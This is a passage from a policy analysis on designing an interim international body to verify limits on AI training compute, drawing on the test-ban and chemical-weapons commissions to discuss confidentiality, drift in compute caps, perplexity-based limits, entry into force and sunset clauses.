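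The objection is strongest when a government is behind the leak. An engineer who passed a training method to their own government could go home, where no prosecutor would act. The OPCW would have much the same problem, since its director-general could do little more than ask member states for further action. The interim body would also struggle to compensate the company, because the theft of a leading model's weights could cost far more than the body's whole $47 million budget, and insurance bought for $1 million a year would be unlikely to cover the loss.

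The body should avoid holding any secret whose loss it could not compensate. If weights, training methods and logs never leave the operator's site, a dishonest employee in the body's office could leak only chip counts, power readings and test summaries, which would be embarrassing but seldom ruinous. Inspectors could still remember and reveal what they saw on site, so the few who see training methods should come from countries that the operator's government has accepted.

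The body could put a different hidden mark in each government's copy of the reports it sends to members, while keeping the contents identical. If a copy appeared in a newspaper or a rival company's files, the mark would show which government's copy it was. Even without a treaty, members could then penalize that government by suspending its access to Protected data.

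## Keeping the verification system up to date

Confidentiality rules can last for decades, but monitors wear out and the limits they check can lose their meaning. An interim body may also wait years for its treaty to enter into force, and by then a design that was sensible at signature can be out of date.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could have entered into force as early as September 1998, two years after it opened for signature. Its drafters scheduled a conference ten years after entry into force to review the treaty in light of new science. The treaty is still not in force, so the ten years have not begun.

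### What the negotiators fixed in 1996

CTBTO's edition of the treaty shows that the technical rules sit in three places, and that each has its own procedure for changes.

| Rule | Where it is | How to change it after entry into force | What the commission can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four monitoring technologies | Main text | Formal amendment | Nothing |
| Number and location of stations | Annex to the protocol | Simplified procedure, if the affected states agree | Recommend changes to the first conference |
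| Specifications and procedures | Operating manuals | Secretariat proposes, Executive Council approves | Edit the drafts |

A formal amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all states parties, with none against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. According to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, each state can therefore block a change either by voting no or by voting yes and never ratifying. If the treaty took effect with 187 parties, at least 94 would have to vote yes and then ratify.

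Under the simplified procedure, the director-general has 60 days to assess a proposed change, the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and states then have 90 days to object. If no state objects to a favourable recommendation, members can approve the change within about eight months.

Neither procedure is available yet, because the treaty allows changes only after it enters into force. Signatories could negotiate a separate agreement instead. States did something similar in 1994, when they changed the seabed-mining rules of the UN law of the sea convention a few months before it took effect. For the test ban, though, new negotiations would give any government that disliked the treaty a chance to reopen negotiations on the rest of it.

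Satellites are the most important tool outside the monitoring system. The treaty commits its parties to examining satellite monitoring as a possible addition. By 2002 companies were selling images that showed details one metre across, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) rated satellite imagery a "major" contributor to monitoring underground tests.

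*Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification* (Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues, 2025) describes what commercial satellite images could add today. The images can show drilling towers, cables and fresh digging before a test, and craters or rockslides after one. Radar satellites can also measure how the ground has moved. But the same activity often has several possible explanations, and a small underground test may leave little to see. For example, Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening nuclear test ban monitoring and verification* reports a new tunnel and drilling at Lop Nur but could not establish their exact purpose.

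Governments may still use their own satellites, and can cite what they find when they ask for an inspection. This favours states with advanced technology. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012) notes that the United States can add new methods to its national monitoring, while the treaty fixes the technologies and sites of the shared network. The study judged American monitoring superior, but said secrecy limited its use in diplomacy. An AI agreement that listed only chip counts and power meters could create the same imbalance, with other members relying on the United States or China for anything newer.

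### What the commission could renew

The commission has been able to replace almost everything that the treaty does not name. Noble gas detection is the best example. Before the network existed, only a few laboratories could measure radioactive xenon, and they did it by hand. In CTBTO's *Noble gas detection system reaches maturity*, the physicist Matthias Auer recalls that the early equipment was "not really suitable for CTBT monitoring purposes". The treaty nevertheless requires 40 stations to be capable of detecting noble gases when it enters into force.

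*Next Generation Noble Gas Systems Acceptance Process* (Plenteda and Kalinowski, 2018) reports that the commission told its secretariat in 1999 to test what was possible. Several countries then built automatic devices that use charcoal to separate xenon from the air. A newer generation is more sensitive and more reliable, and the secretariat installed five of these systems in 2025. Nobody had to amend the treaty, because it requires a capability, not a specific instrument.

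The data centre has also been rewriting its software for seismic and sound data, in a project phase that began in December 2018. In 2025 the commission's working group on verification approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA. The program works out which signals from different stations belong to the same event by estimating how probable those signals would be if an event had happened at a particular place and time. Analysts will start their own review from its list of events. The network that carries the data is in its third generation, and in May 2025 the secretariat began looking for companies to build the fourth.

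Ageing hardware is harder to deal with. In its 2025 annual report, CTBTO warns that it is "not viable" to keep running equipment past its useful life. That year the commission worked on 62 replacement projects at certified facilities and finished 13. At that rate, replacing the equipment at all of the roughly 320 certified stations and noble gas systems would take about 25 years. This estimate relies on a single year of data, and some instruments have lasted longer than planned, but the commission does have a backlog of replacements.

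Since 2023, the secretariat has been developing a long-term plan for sustaining the network. CTBTO expects to update the plan every six years. Members were still discussing its next stage in 2025, the year they froze the budget. Money therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to renewing the network than the treaty's wording.

### Does the system exceed expectations?

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and campaigns for the treaty, said in October 2026 that the system was "more effective than envisioned by the treaty's negotiators". Published figures partly support this. According to the National Research Council, a 2002 study predicted that the completed network would detect and identify explosions of at least 1,000 tons in every environment, if nobody tried to hide them. The 500-tonne limit that Floyd gave during the Lop Nur dispute is about half that, even though the network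 is still incomplete. CTBTO's *Improvements of the Technical Capability of the Verification Regime Since 2000* (2009) attributes the improvement to the growing number of stations and better designs, especially for low-frequency sound.

But the comparison is loose. American scientists produced the 1,000-ton figure six years after the negotiations, so it may not match what the negotiators expected. In the same study, they thought the network could detect underground explosions of 10 to 100 tons, though confirming that even somewhat larger ones were nuclear might take an inspection. The system has probably improved on early expectations, but it is unclear by how much.

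The commission had a fixed target, a major advantage that a body verifying limits on AI training would not have. An explosion of 500 tonnes shakes the ground as hard as it did in 1996, so better instruments lead directly to better monitoring.

### How a compute limit drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. If members agree on a cap of *T* operations, then *t* years later a training run at the cap can produce a model that would originally have needed *T* × *gᵗ* operations. If *g* = 3, the factor after five years is 3⁵, or 243. Under the illustrative cap of 10²⁷ operations, a company could then legally train a model that would originally have needed 2.4 × 10²⁹.

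Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. This makes *g* about 2.8, and probably between 1.8 and 5.3. The paper's data end in 2023, and progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That covers improvement from every cause, so it is not an estimate of *g*. But if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a *g* of 3 would become 9, because two years of progress would fit into one.

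| Yearly factor *g* | Drift after 2 years | Drift after 5 years | Time until the cap allows ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3 times | 19 times | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 9 times | 243 times | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 | 28 times | about 4,200 times | 1.4 years |
| 9 | 81 times | about 59,000 times | 1 year |

A six-year review, like the one planned for the test-ban network, would be far too slow for AI. At *g* = 3, the cap would have drifted by a factor of 729 before the first review.

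Drift can also undermine an agreement that has more than one threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review treaty proposals with compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One proposal would allow only an international laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations, and would ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The upper limit is 250 times the lower one, so if *g* were 3 and nobody revised the numbers, after about five years any company could stay under the lower limit and still train a model that the ban was meant to prevent.

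Members could lower the cap to keep up, but verification would become harder. To offset a 243-fold drift, they would have to cut the cap from 10²⁷ to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The 100,000-chip site from the earlier examples would reach the new cap in 29 hours instead of 290 days, and a site with 1,000 of the same chips would reach it in four months instead of 79 years. Inspectors could no longer ignore small sites, and 48 hours' notice of a visit would give a large site enough time to complete a prohibited run.

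The monitors would also become outdated. Some of the power-monitoring experiments described earlier used a single type of chip, and newer chips may draw current differently. The test-ban commission reviews a station's certification after any equipment change that significantly affects its data. An AI body should likewise retest its monitors whenever a host installs a new type of chip.

### The dispute over perplexity

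Compute is an unreliable guide to ability, so some developers want to measure models more directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

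Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. If the model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a model could have. A more efficient training method would lower a model's perplexity, and the company using it would reach the limit sooner. A perplexity limit would therefore account for improvements in training efficiency, which are the main cause of drift in a compute cap.

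Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The most serious problem for a treaty is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If companies relied more on this kind of training, a fixed perplexity limit would also allow more capable models over time. A company could also game the limit by training a model to predict the test text badly while keeping its other skills. Evaluators could make this harder by using secret, newly written text, but they would still miss abilities that perplexity does not measure.

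Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could still help an interim body update a compute cap. Evaluators could compare models trained with the same amount of compute in different years. If the newer ones predicted text much better, training would have become more efficient and the body would need to revise the cap. The body would have to make these measurements itself rather than rely on OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be subject to any limit that governments based on the results.

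### Four ways to keep rules current

The remedies below can work together, and each has a weakness that another could partly offset.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General duties in the treaty, numbers in an annex | A new ratification for every technical change | Parliaments cannot be sure how strict the rules will become |
| A technical committee that can change the numbers | Long waits between conferences | Governments may choose experts who protect national companies |
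| Expiry dates on standards | Old standards that survive through neglect | A member could block renewal and leave a gap |
| Money reserved for replacement | Repeated disputes over new equipment | Members may spend it when other money is short |

The treaty could require members to verify how much compute goes into training, and leave the compute cap and the approved verification methods to an annex. Unlike the test-ban treaty, it should let members change the annex from the day of signature. The first conference after entry into force could then confirm the changes. Governments should publish the current annex when they ask their parliaments to ratify, so that legislators know what they are approving.

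**A technical committee.** Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty under which states would review the threshold at least once a year, and they cite researchers who want revisions as often as every couple of months. At *g* = 3, a cap drifts by a factor of 3 in a year but by only 1.2 in two months. The test ban's simplified procedure takes eight months, which would allow a factor of about 2. Giving officials the job of revising a threshold has domestic precedents. The EU's AI Act assigns revisions of its threshold to the EU AI Office, and a 2023 US executive order gave the same task to the secretary of commerce.

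The committee could also use a formula that cuts the cap by a factor of 3 each year unless its members agree on a better estimate. Even if 3 were wrong, the formula would be better than a fixed cap. If the true *g* were 5.3, the cap would be 17 times too loose after five years, compared with about 4,200 times for a fixed cap. If the true *g* were only 1.8, the cap would be about 13 times too strict, and companies would notice and report the problem.

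A standard for chip monitors could expire after 18 months unless staff retested it on current hardware. The old monitors should keep running after the standard expires, so that no member can use the deadline to end monitoring. Staff would mark the monitors' readings as coming from an expired standard until members approved a new one. These expiry dates would apply only to individual standards and would be separate from any expiry date for the body's whole mandate.

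An AI body should save for replacement equipment from its first year. The test-ban commission postponed many replacements and then had to ask for money while members were trying to hold spending down. If the $13 million set of chips in the earlier budget stayed useful for three years, an AI body would need to save $4.3 million a year to replace it, about 9 percent of its yearly budget. If the chips stayed useful for two years, it would need to save $6.5 million a year, or 14 percent.

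### Preventing quiet changes

Flexible rules could let governments weaken a limit without much public attention. A government whose companies were close to the cap might present an increase as a routine update for faster chips, in an annex that few outsiders read. The committee could also weaken the limit without changing the number, by changing what counts towards it. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to include compute used after the main stage of training. If reinforcement learning made up half of the compute behind a model, a decision to stop counting it would in effect double the cap.

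Fixed rules do not solve this problem. At *g* = 3, a cap left unchanged for two years becomes nine times weaker, without any government having to propose or defend the change.

Members could make it harder to loosen a limit than to tighten it. The committee could lower the cap on its own by up to a factor of 5 a year, but only the full membership could raise it or change what it counts. However, the cap could stay too strict if efficiency gains slowed and some members refused to correct it. Governments may also dislike giving experts the power to tighten a commitment their parliaments approved, which is why the yearly reduction needs a maximum.

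The test-ban treaty has two other safeguards worth copying. If one state objects to a technical change, including on the ground that it is not really technical, the full conference decides. The simplified procedure also cannot be used to change the rules for on-site inspections. In an AI agreement, the committee should have no power to change inspectors' access or the confidentiality rules.

The committee should also publish its estimate of *g* after every review, along with the amount of compute that a model trained at the current cap would have needed when the agreement began. If that amount keeps rising, the cap is getting weaker, even if the number in the annex hasn't changed.

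## Setting time limits and avoiding permanent limbo

An interim body could keep its rules and monitors up to date and still wait for a treaty that never takes effect. The CTBTO commission has been in this limbo for most of its existence, because the treaty it serves has not entered into force and members have not abandoned it. The OPCW commission, which had a similar mandate, finished in a little over four years. The difference is mainly due to the treaties' entry-into-force rules.

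### Any 65 states or all 44

Under the US Department of State's text of *Article XXI Entry into Force*, the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, which could come from any states. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) quotes the commission's chair as saying "There is now no turning back." When Hungary ratified, neither the United States nor Russia had done so, although they were the only states that openly possessed chemical weapons.

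The fixed date put pressure on governments that had not yet ratified. American officials warned that if the United States ratified late, it would have to accept decisions made without it, and its chemical companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Signatories that missed the date also could not supply inspectors or staff, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Senate Action on Chemical Treaty Puts Pressure on Russian Duma*. In *The CWC Imperative*, Berger (1997), the US national security adviser, wrote that the treaty would take effect the next week "with or without us". The Senate approved it the following day by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997) records.

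The deadline did not prompt every state to ratify in time. On 25 April the lower house of Russia's parliament postponed its decision because of "very difficult economic conditions", according to RFE/RL (1997). Russia ratified that November, after the OPCW had started inspections without it.

Carlson (2019), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, explains that key states wanted every country capable of testing to join before the treaty bound anyone, so the negotiators rejected a simple number of ratifications as the threshold. The United States proposed requiring ratification by all states with nuclear reactors, subject to a waiver. Once the five recognized nuclear powers had ratified, the waiver would have let a majority of the ratifying states call a conference to decide whether to go ahead without the others. Britain did not support the waiver, and the final text has none. The treaty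 requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, which had reactors and took part in the 1996 negotiations. Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, points out that 35 of them had already promised under another treaty not to possess nuclear weapons, so waiting for them added little.

The American waiver would not have brought the treaty into force, because two of the five nuclear powers, the United States and China, have never ratified. A waiver that depends on the most reluctant states gives them nearly as much power to block a treaty as a veto would.

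India objected to the rule at the time as unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, according to *History of the Treaty*, an account by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Conference on Disarmament could not reach consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The signatories who founded the commission two months later knew that one of the 44 required states opposed the treaty, but they still did not expect a long wait. Ban Ki-moon, who had once chaired the commission, returned to it as UN Secretary-General and called the delay "distressing" in a speech quoted in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013).

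### Nine missing ratifications

CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) announced the 179th ratification on 7 July 2026. By October the treaty had 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia remains a signatory but in 2023 withdrew the ratification it had made in 2000. The other eight were already on the list of missing states published by ADST (2016), an American diplomatic history group.

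The total number of ratifications is a poor measure of progress. Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, counted 166, of which 36 came from the 44 required states. By 2026 the total had risen by 13, but the number from the required states had fallen to 35.

Russia remains a signatory and a member of the commission, and its government blames the United States for the treaty not taking effect, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Russia could withdraw its ratification more easily because the treaty was not in force. Otherwise, Article IX of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) would have required it to give six months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The few earlier withdrawals of ratification discussed in Arms Control Law's *Palestine’s withdrawal of its instrument of accession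 to the CWC (Part 2)* also involved treaties that were not yet in force, though none dealt with weapons.

In late 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order's meaning was unclear, because the Department of Energy does the testing and later statements from senior officials did not settle whether Trump meant explosions (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Russia also threatened to test (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The experts interviewed by Losey (2025, *Experts*) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. By Koplow's count the United States has carried out 1,032 nuclear explosions and China 45, so China would probably learn more from new tests than the United States would.

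In September 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the United States had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though the association believed the White House was still exploring its options. It also said progress on the nine missing ratifications had "ground to a halt".

### How each commission ends

| Commission | Event that ends it | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
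| IAEA | The first general conference meets and the agency has a board | October 1957 |
| OPCW | Close of the first conference of states parties | May 1997 |
| International Criminal Court | Close of the first meeting of the court's assembly | September 2002 |
| CTBTO | Close of the first conference of states parties | Not yet |
| BBNJ | Close of the first conference of the parties | Planned for January 2027 |

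All five founding texts end the commission at an event rather than on a fixed date, and that event cannot happen until the treaty is in force. This makes the handover smooth, because the commission survives until the permanent organization can take over its property and staff. It becomes a problem only if the treaty stalls. The CTBTO resolution has no end date, no scheduled review and no instructions for what to do if the treaty never takes effect. It provides for transferring the commission's assets and debts only to the permanent organization, so members who wanted to close the commission early would have to work out who should take them over.

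Kenyon and Sims recognized this risk in 2000, when they wrote that the test-ban commission was likely to last longer than the chemical weapons commission, which had lasted four years. They still used the same termination clause for their proposed biological weapons commission. Negotiations on the biological treaty collapsed the next year. If the effort had instead failed after the treaty was signed, that commission would have had no way to end.

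### Conferences meant to speed ratification

The treaty makes some provision for delay. Under Article XIV, if three years pass without entry into force, the states that have ratified can hold a conference and agree by consensus on ways to speed up entry into force. States that have signed but not ratified may attend only as observers. The ratifying states have no power to change the list of 44.

The first Article XIV conference met in Vienna in October 1999, where 92 states unanimously adopted a declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CTBT Article XIV Conferences*. Within days, the US Senate rejected the treaty. The Acronym Institute judged the 2003 conference "barely visible on any significant political radar". More than 86 states attended the thirteenth conference, in September 2023, and appointed Norway and Panama to encourage more ratifications. Russia withdrew its ratification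 within two months. As of August 2025, CTBTO had reported one new ratification since that conference, by Papua New Guinea.

The conferences cost little, and they give small states an occasion to announce that they are joining. Several of the 44 required states ratified in the decade after 1999, though nobody can tell how much the meetings contributed. The conferences' declarations have not persuaded any government that has a strategic reason to stay out.

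### What limbo costs and what it preserves

The most obvious drawback is that no state can demand an inspection, so there is no agreed way to settle a dispute like the one over Lop Nur. Funding is also less secure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that some countries may stop paying if they no longer believe the treaty will take effect. Arrears have many causes, but a government looking for savings can more easily cut funding for a body that is officially temporary. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that financial problems threatened the monitoring.

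The commission's authority is also doubtful. Most experts think a signatory would break international law by testing, because a test would defeat the treaty's purpose, but Carlson notes that not everyone accepts this. Carlson also reports a concern that some signatories could use the delay as a pretext to renounce the treaty. Koplow doubts that governments will support provisional arrangements indefinitely.

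However, the commission has a working network, which sends governments about 14 terabytes of data and analysis every year. In 2016 the UN Security Council said that the monitoring contributed to regional stability even without the treaty in force. The norm against testing has also held up fairly well. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none of them has signed it. The commission doesn't deserve all the credit, since the United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before there was a treaty. But a government considering a secret test has to take into account that the monitoring stations might detect it.

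The test ban is probably better off with a commission in limbo than with none. An AI body would gain less from a long wait, because its monitors would go out of date much faster than seismic stations do.

### Would a sunset clause have helped?

A sunset clause ends a mandate on a set date unless members renew it. If the 1996 resolution had given the commission five years at a time, members would have faced a sixth renewal in November 2026. If each renewal had a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in six would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. With a 10 percent chance each time, it would be 47 percent. The real odds would have varied a lot from one renewal to the next. The 2006 renewal would have come a few weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test, when few governments would have wanted to switch off the stations.

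The threat of closure would probably not have produced many ratifications. India, Pakistan and North Korea are not members of the commission, and American senators who opposed the treaty would hardly have voted for it to save its secretariat. The chemical weapons deadline worked because the Convention was about to enter into force without the holdouts. A sunset clause would have threatened the commission, which mattered mostly to governments that had already ratified.

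A better argument for a deadline is that it forces members to look at alternatives. In 2005 campaigners proposed voluntary confidence-building measures at former test sites. According to the Arms Control Association, some states dismissed the idea as premature, and it was still only a proposal when the United States made its accusation in 2026. A scheduled review in, say, 2011 might have made governments reconsider it without putting the network at risk.

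### The rule an AI treaty should use

Treaty negotiators can do more to prevent limbo than the interim body's founders can. An AI treaty that took effect after any 30 ratifications might not bind any state with an advanced model. Requiring ratification by every state on a list would give each of those states a veto. Negotiators could instead require ratification by states that together host 60 percent of advanced AI chips, but a country with more than 40 percent could then block the treaty alone.

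One way to avoid permanent limbo is to bring the treaty into force in two steps. Declarations and inspections could start among the first 20 states to ratify, while the cap on training runs would wait until both the United States and China had ratified. Inspectors would get real practice even if the cap stalled. Some governments would refuse to open their data centres while rivals kept theirs closed, so 20 ratifications might be hard to reach.

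The treaty should also say what happens if the second step never comes. For example, after five years two thirds of the ratifying states could vote to apply the cap among themselves, regardless of which states had ratified. Adding such a rule later is difficult. Koplow proposes a second agreement that would let each state waive the 44-state requirement for itself. Carlson examines four similar routes, including a new treaty and provisional application, and considers them unrealistic because they would split the ratifying states unless there was consensus among those states.

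### Four designs for the body's lifespan

The table assumes 30 members, all voting, with a two-thirds majority for important decisions.

| Design | If members do nothing | Votes needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with renewal by vote | The body closes | 20 to continue | 11 states can close it |
| Automatic renewal | The body continues | 20 to stop | 11 states can keep it in limbo |
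| Review triggers | The body continues, but members have to meet | None to start a review; 20 to change anything | Members meet and postpone the decision |
| Conversion to a permanent technical service | A smaller body carries on | 20 to choose something else | Governments treat it as a substitute for a treaty |

The first two designs, a fixed term and automatic renewal, differ only in whether the body's supporters or its opponents need 20 votes. If 15 states were in favour and 15 against, the body would close under a fixed term but continue under automatic renewal.

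Diplomats already have a tool for automatic renewal, the silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. The test-ban states used one to choose the Philippines and Sweden to lead the 2025 conference. The normal version would be dangerous for an AI verification body because a single objection could end it, so an objection to renewal should only force a debate.

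At a 2011 event at the Stimson Center, an American research institute, experts discussed a similar idea for the test-ban commission, which was to drop "Preparatory" and "Provisional" from the names of the commission and its secretariat. Critics replied that this would be merely symbolic and would look like giving up on the treaty. A new name would not be enough for an AI body. As a technical service, it would need a smaller budget and a mandate that made sense without a treaty, such as testing monitors and keeping measurement standards.

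A combination would work better than any one of the four. Members could treat existing work and new work differently, so that monitors already in place keep running unless 20 states vote to stop them, while new sites, equipment and training need 20 votes to continue. The calendar would be as follows:

1. The first term lasts four years. In year 3, after a review by outside experts, members vote on whether to keep building for another three years. Without 20 votes, building stops at the end of year 4.
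2. Members hold the same vote in year 6, for the three years after year 7.
3. In year 9 they choose between closing the body and turning it into a technical service. If neither option gets 20 votes, it becomes a technical service at the end of year 10.
4. At any time, 20 members can vote to close it.
5. If the treaty takes effect, the body closes at the end of the first conference of states parties.

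### Review triggers

Drafters cannot foresee every development when they set deadlines, so the mandate should also list review triggers, which are events that oblige members to reconsider it. The deadlines below are proposals.

| Trigger | Who confirms it | Deadline | What members decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty has the ratifications it needs | The treaty's depositary | Same day | Nothing; the final training course starts without a vote |
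| No required state has ratified for two years | The depositary | 90 days | Whether preparing for this treaty still makes sense |
| A model passes an agreed danger threshold | Evaluators from three countries | 30 days | Whether to change the tests or the work plan |
| A serious AI incident | Any five members | 14 days | Whether the body has measurements that would help |
| The exit of a state that pays 15% of the budget or hosts a fifth of the monitored chips | The head of the secretariat | 30 days | A new budget, and what the remaining data can still show |

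The two-year trigger counts only the ratifications required for entry into force, so that a stalled treaty doesn't appear to be progressing because small states keep joining. A similar rule for the test-ban treaty would have led to a review in 2014, two years after Indonesia became the most recent of the 44 required states to ratify.

None of these events should close the body automatically, because a hostile government could then end the work by leaving. The capability trigger will cause the most arguments, since a company whose model crosses the threshold has a strong reason to dispute the test. The trigger could also lead to special meetings so often that ministers stop sending anyone senior. Members could address this by capping these meetings at two a year.

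### One design, three futures

Suppose the treaty reaches its threshold after 18 months and takes effect 180 days later. The first trigger releases the training money at once, so a 21-week course could finish almost five weeks before the treaty starts, provided staff had already chosen the trainees. The year 3 vote never takes place because the treaty is already in force. The monitors would be the weak point, since even two test sites running from the first day would have produced only about 1,460 site-days of data, less than half of the 3,000 suggested earlier for proving a low false-alarm rate. The permanent organization should therefore treat the monitors it inherits as still being tested.

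In the second scenario, states sign a treaty in year 2, but a state whose ratification is required refuses to ratify. In year 3, 22 members vote to keep building. The two-year trigger reconvenes them in year 4, and they decide to continue. A member that pays 22 percent of the budget leaves in year 5, and the others have 30 days to agree on cuts. In year 6 only 17 members support more building, so the body opens no new sites after year 7, but its existing monitors keep running because only nine members want to close the body. In year 9 members cannot agree on anything, and the body becomes a technical service at the end of year 10.

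That service might keep the 25 core technical staff proposed earlier, ten other staff and two test sites. At the prices in the earlier budget, with $2 million for offices and $1 million for insurance, it would cost about $17 million a year, a little over a third of the original $47 million. Members would have spent up to $470 million over the ten years. They would have had two votes on whether to keep building and could have closed the body at any time, though some would still call the spending a waste.

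In the third future, governments abandon the treaty in year 5. Governments rarely announce such a decision, so the body would rely on the two-year trigger or the exit of a large member to force a meeting. This time 21 members vote to close the body. Staff stop collecting data within a month, remove the monitors and return or erase operators' records. They publish whatever test methods and failures they can without exposing secrets, so that national institutes can use them.

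Closing the body costs money just when members are least willing to pay. Six months' salary for 100 people would come to $11 million, nearly all of the $12 million reserve proposed earlier. If members had already spent the reserve to cover unpaid dues, they would have to ask the remaining governments for more. They should keep a separate closing fund from the first year.

Former inspectors would still know companies' secrets after the body closed, and an operator that suffered a leak would have nobody to claim against. The founding resolution should name an existing international organization to keep the remaining records, enforce the secrecy agreements and hold the insurance for at least five years after closure. That organization would have to agree before the first pilot, because it would have little reason to accept the job later.
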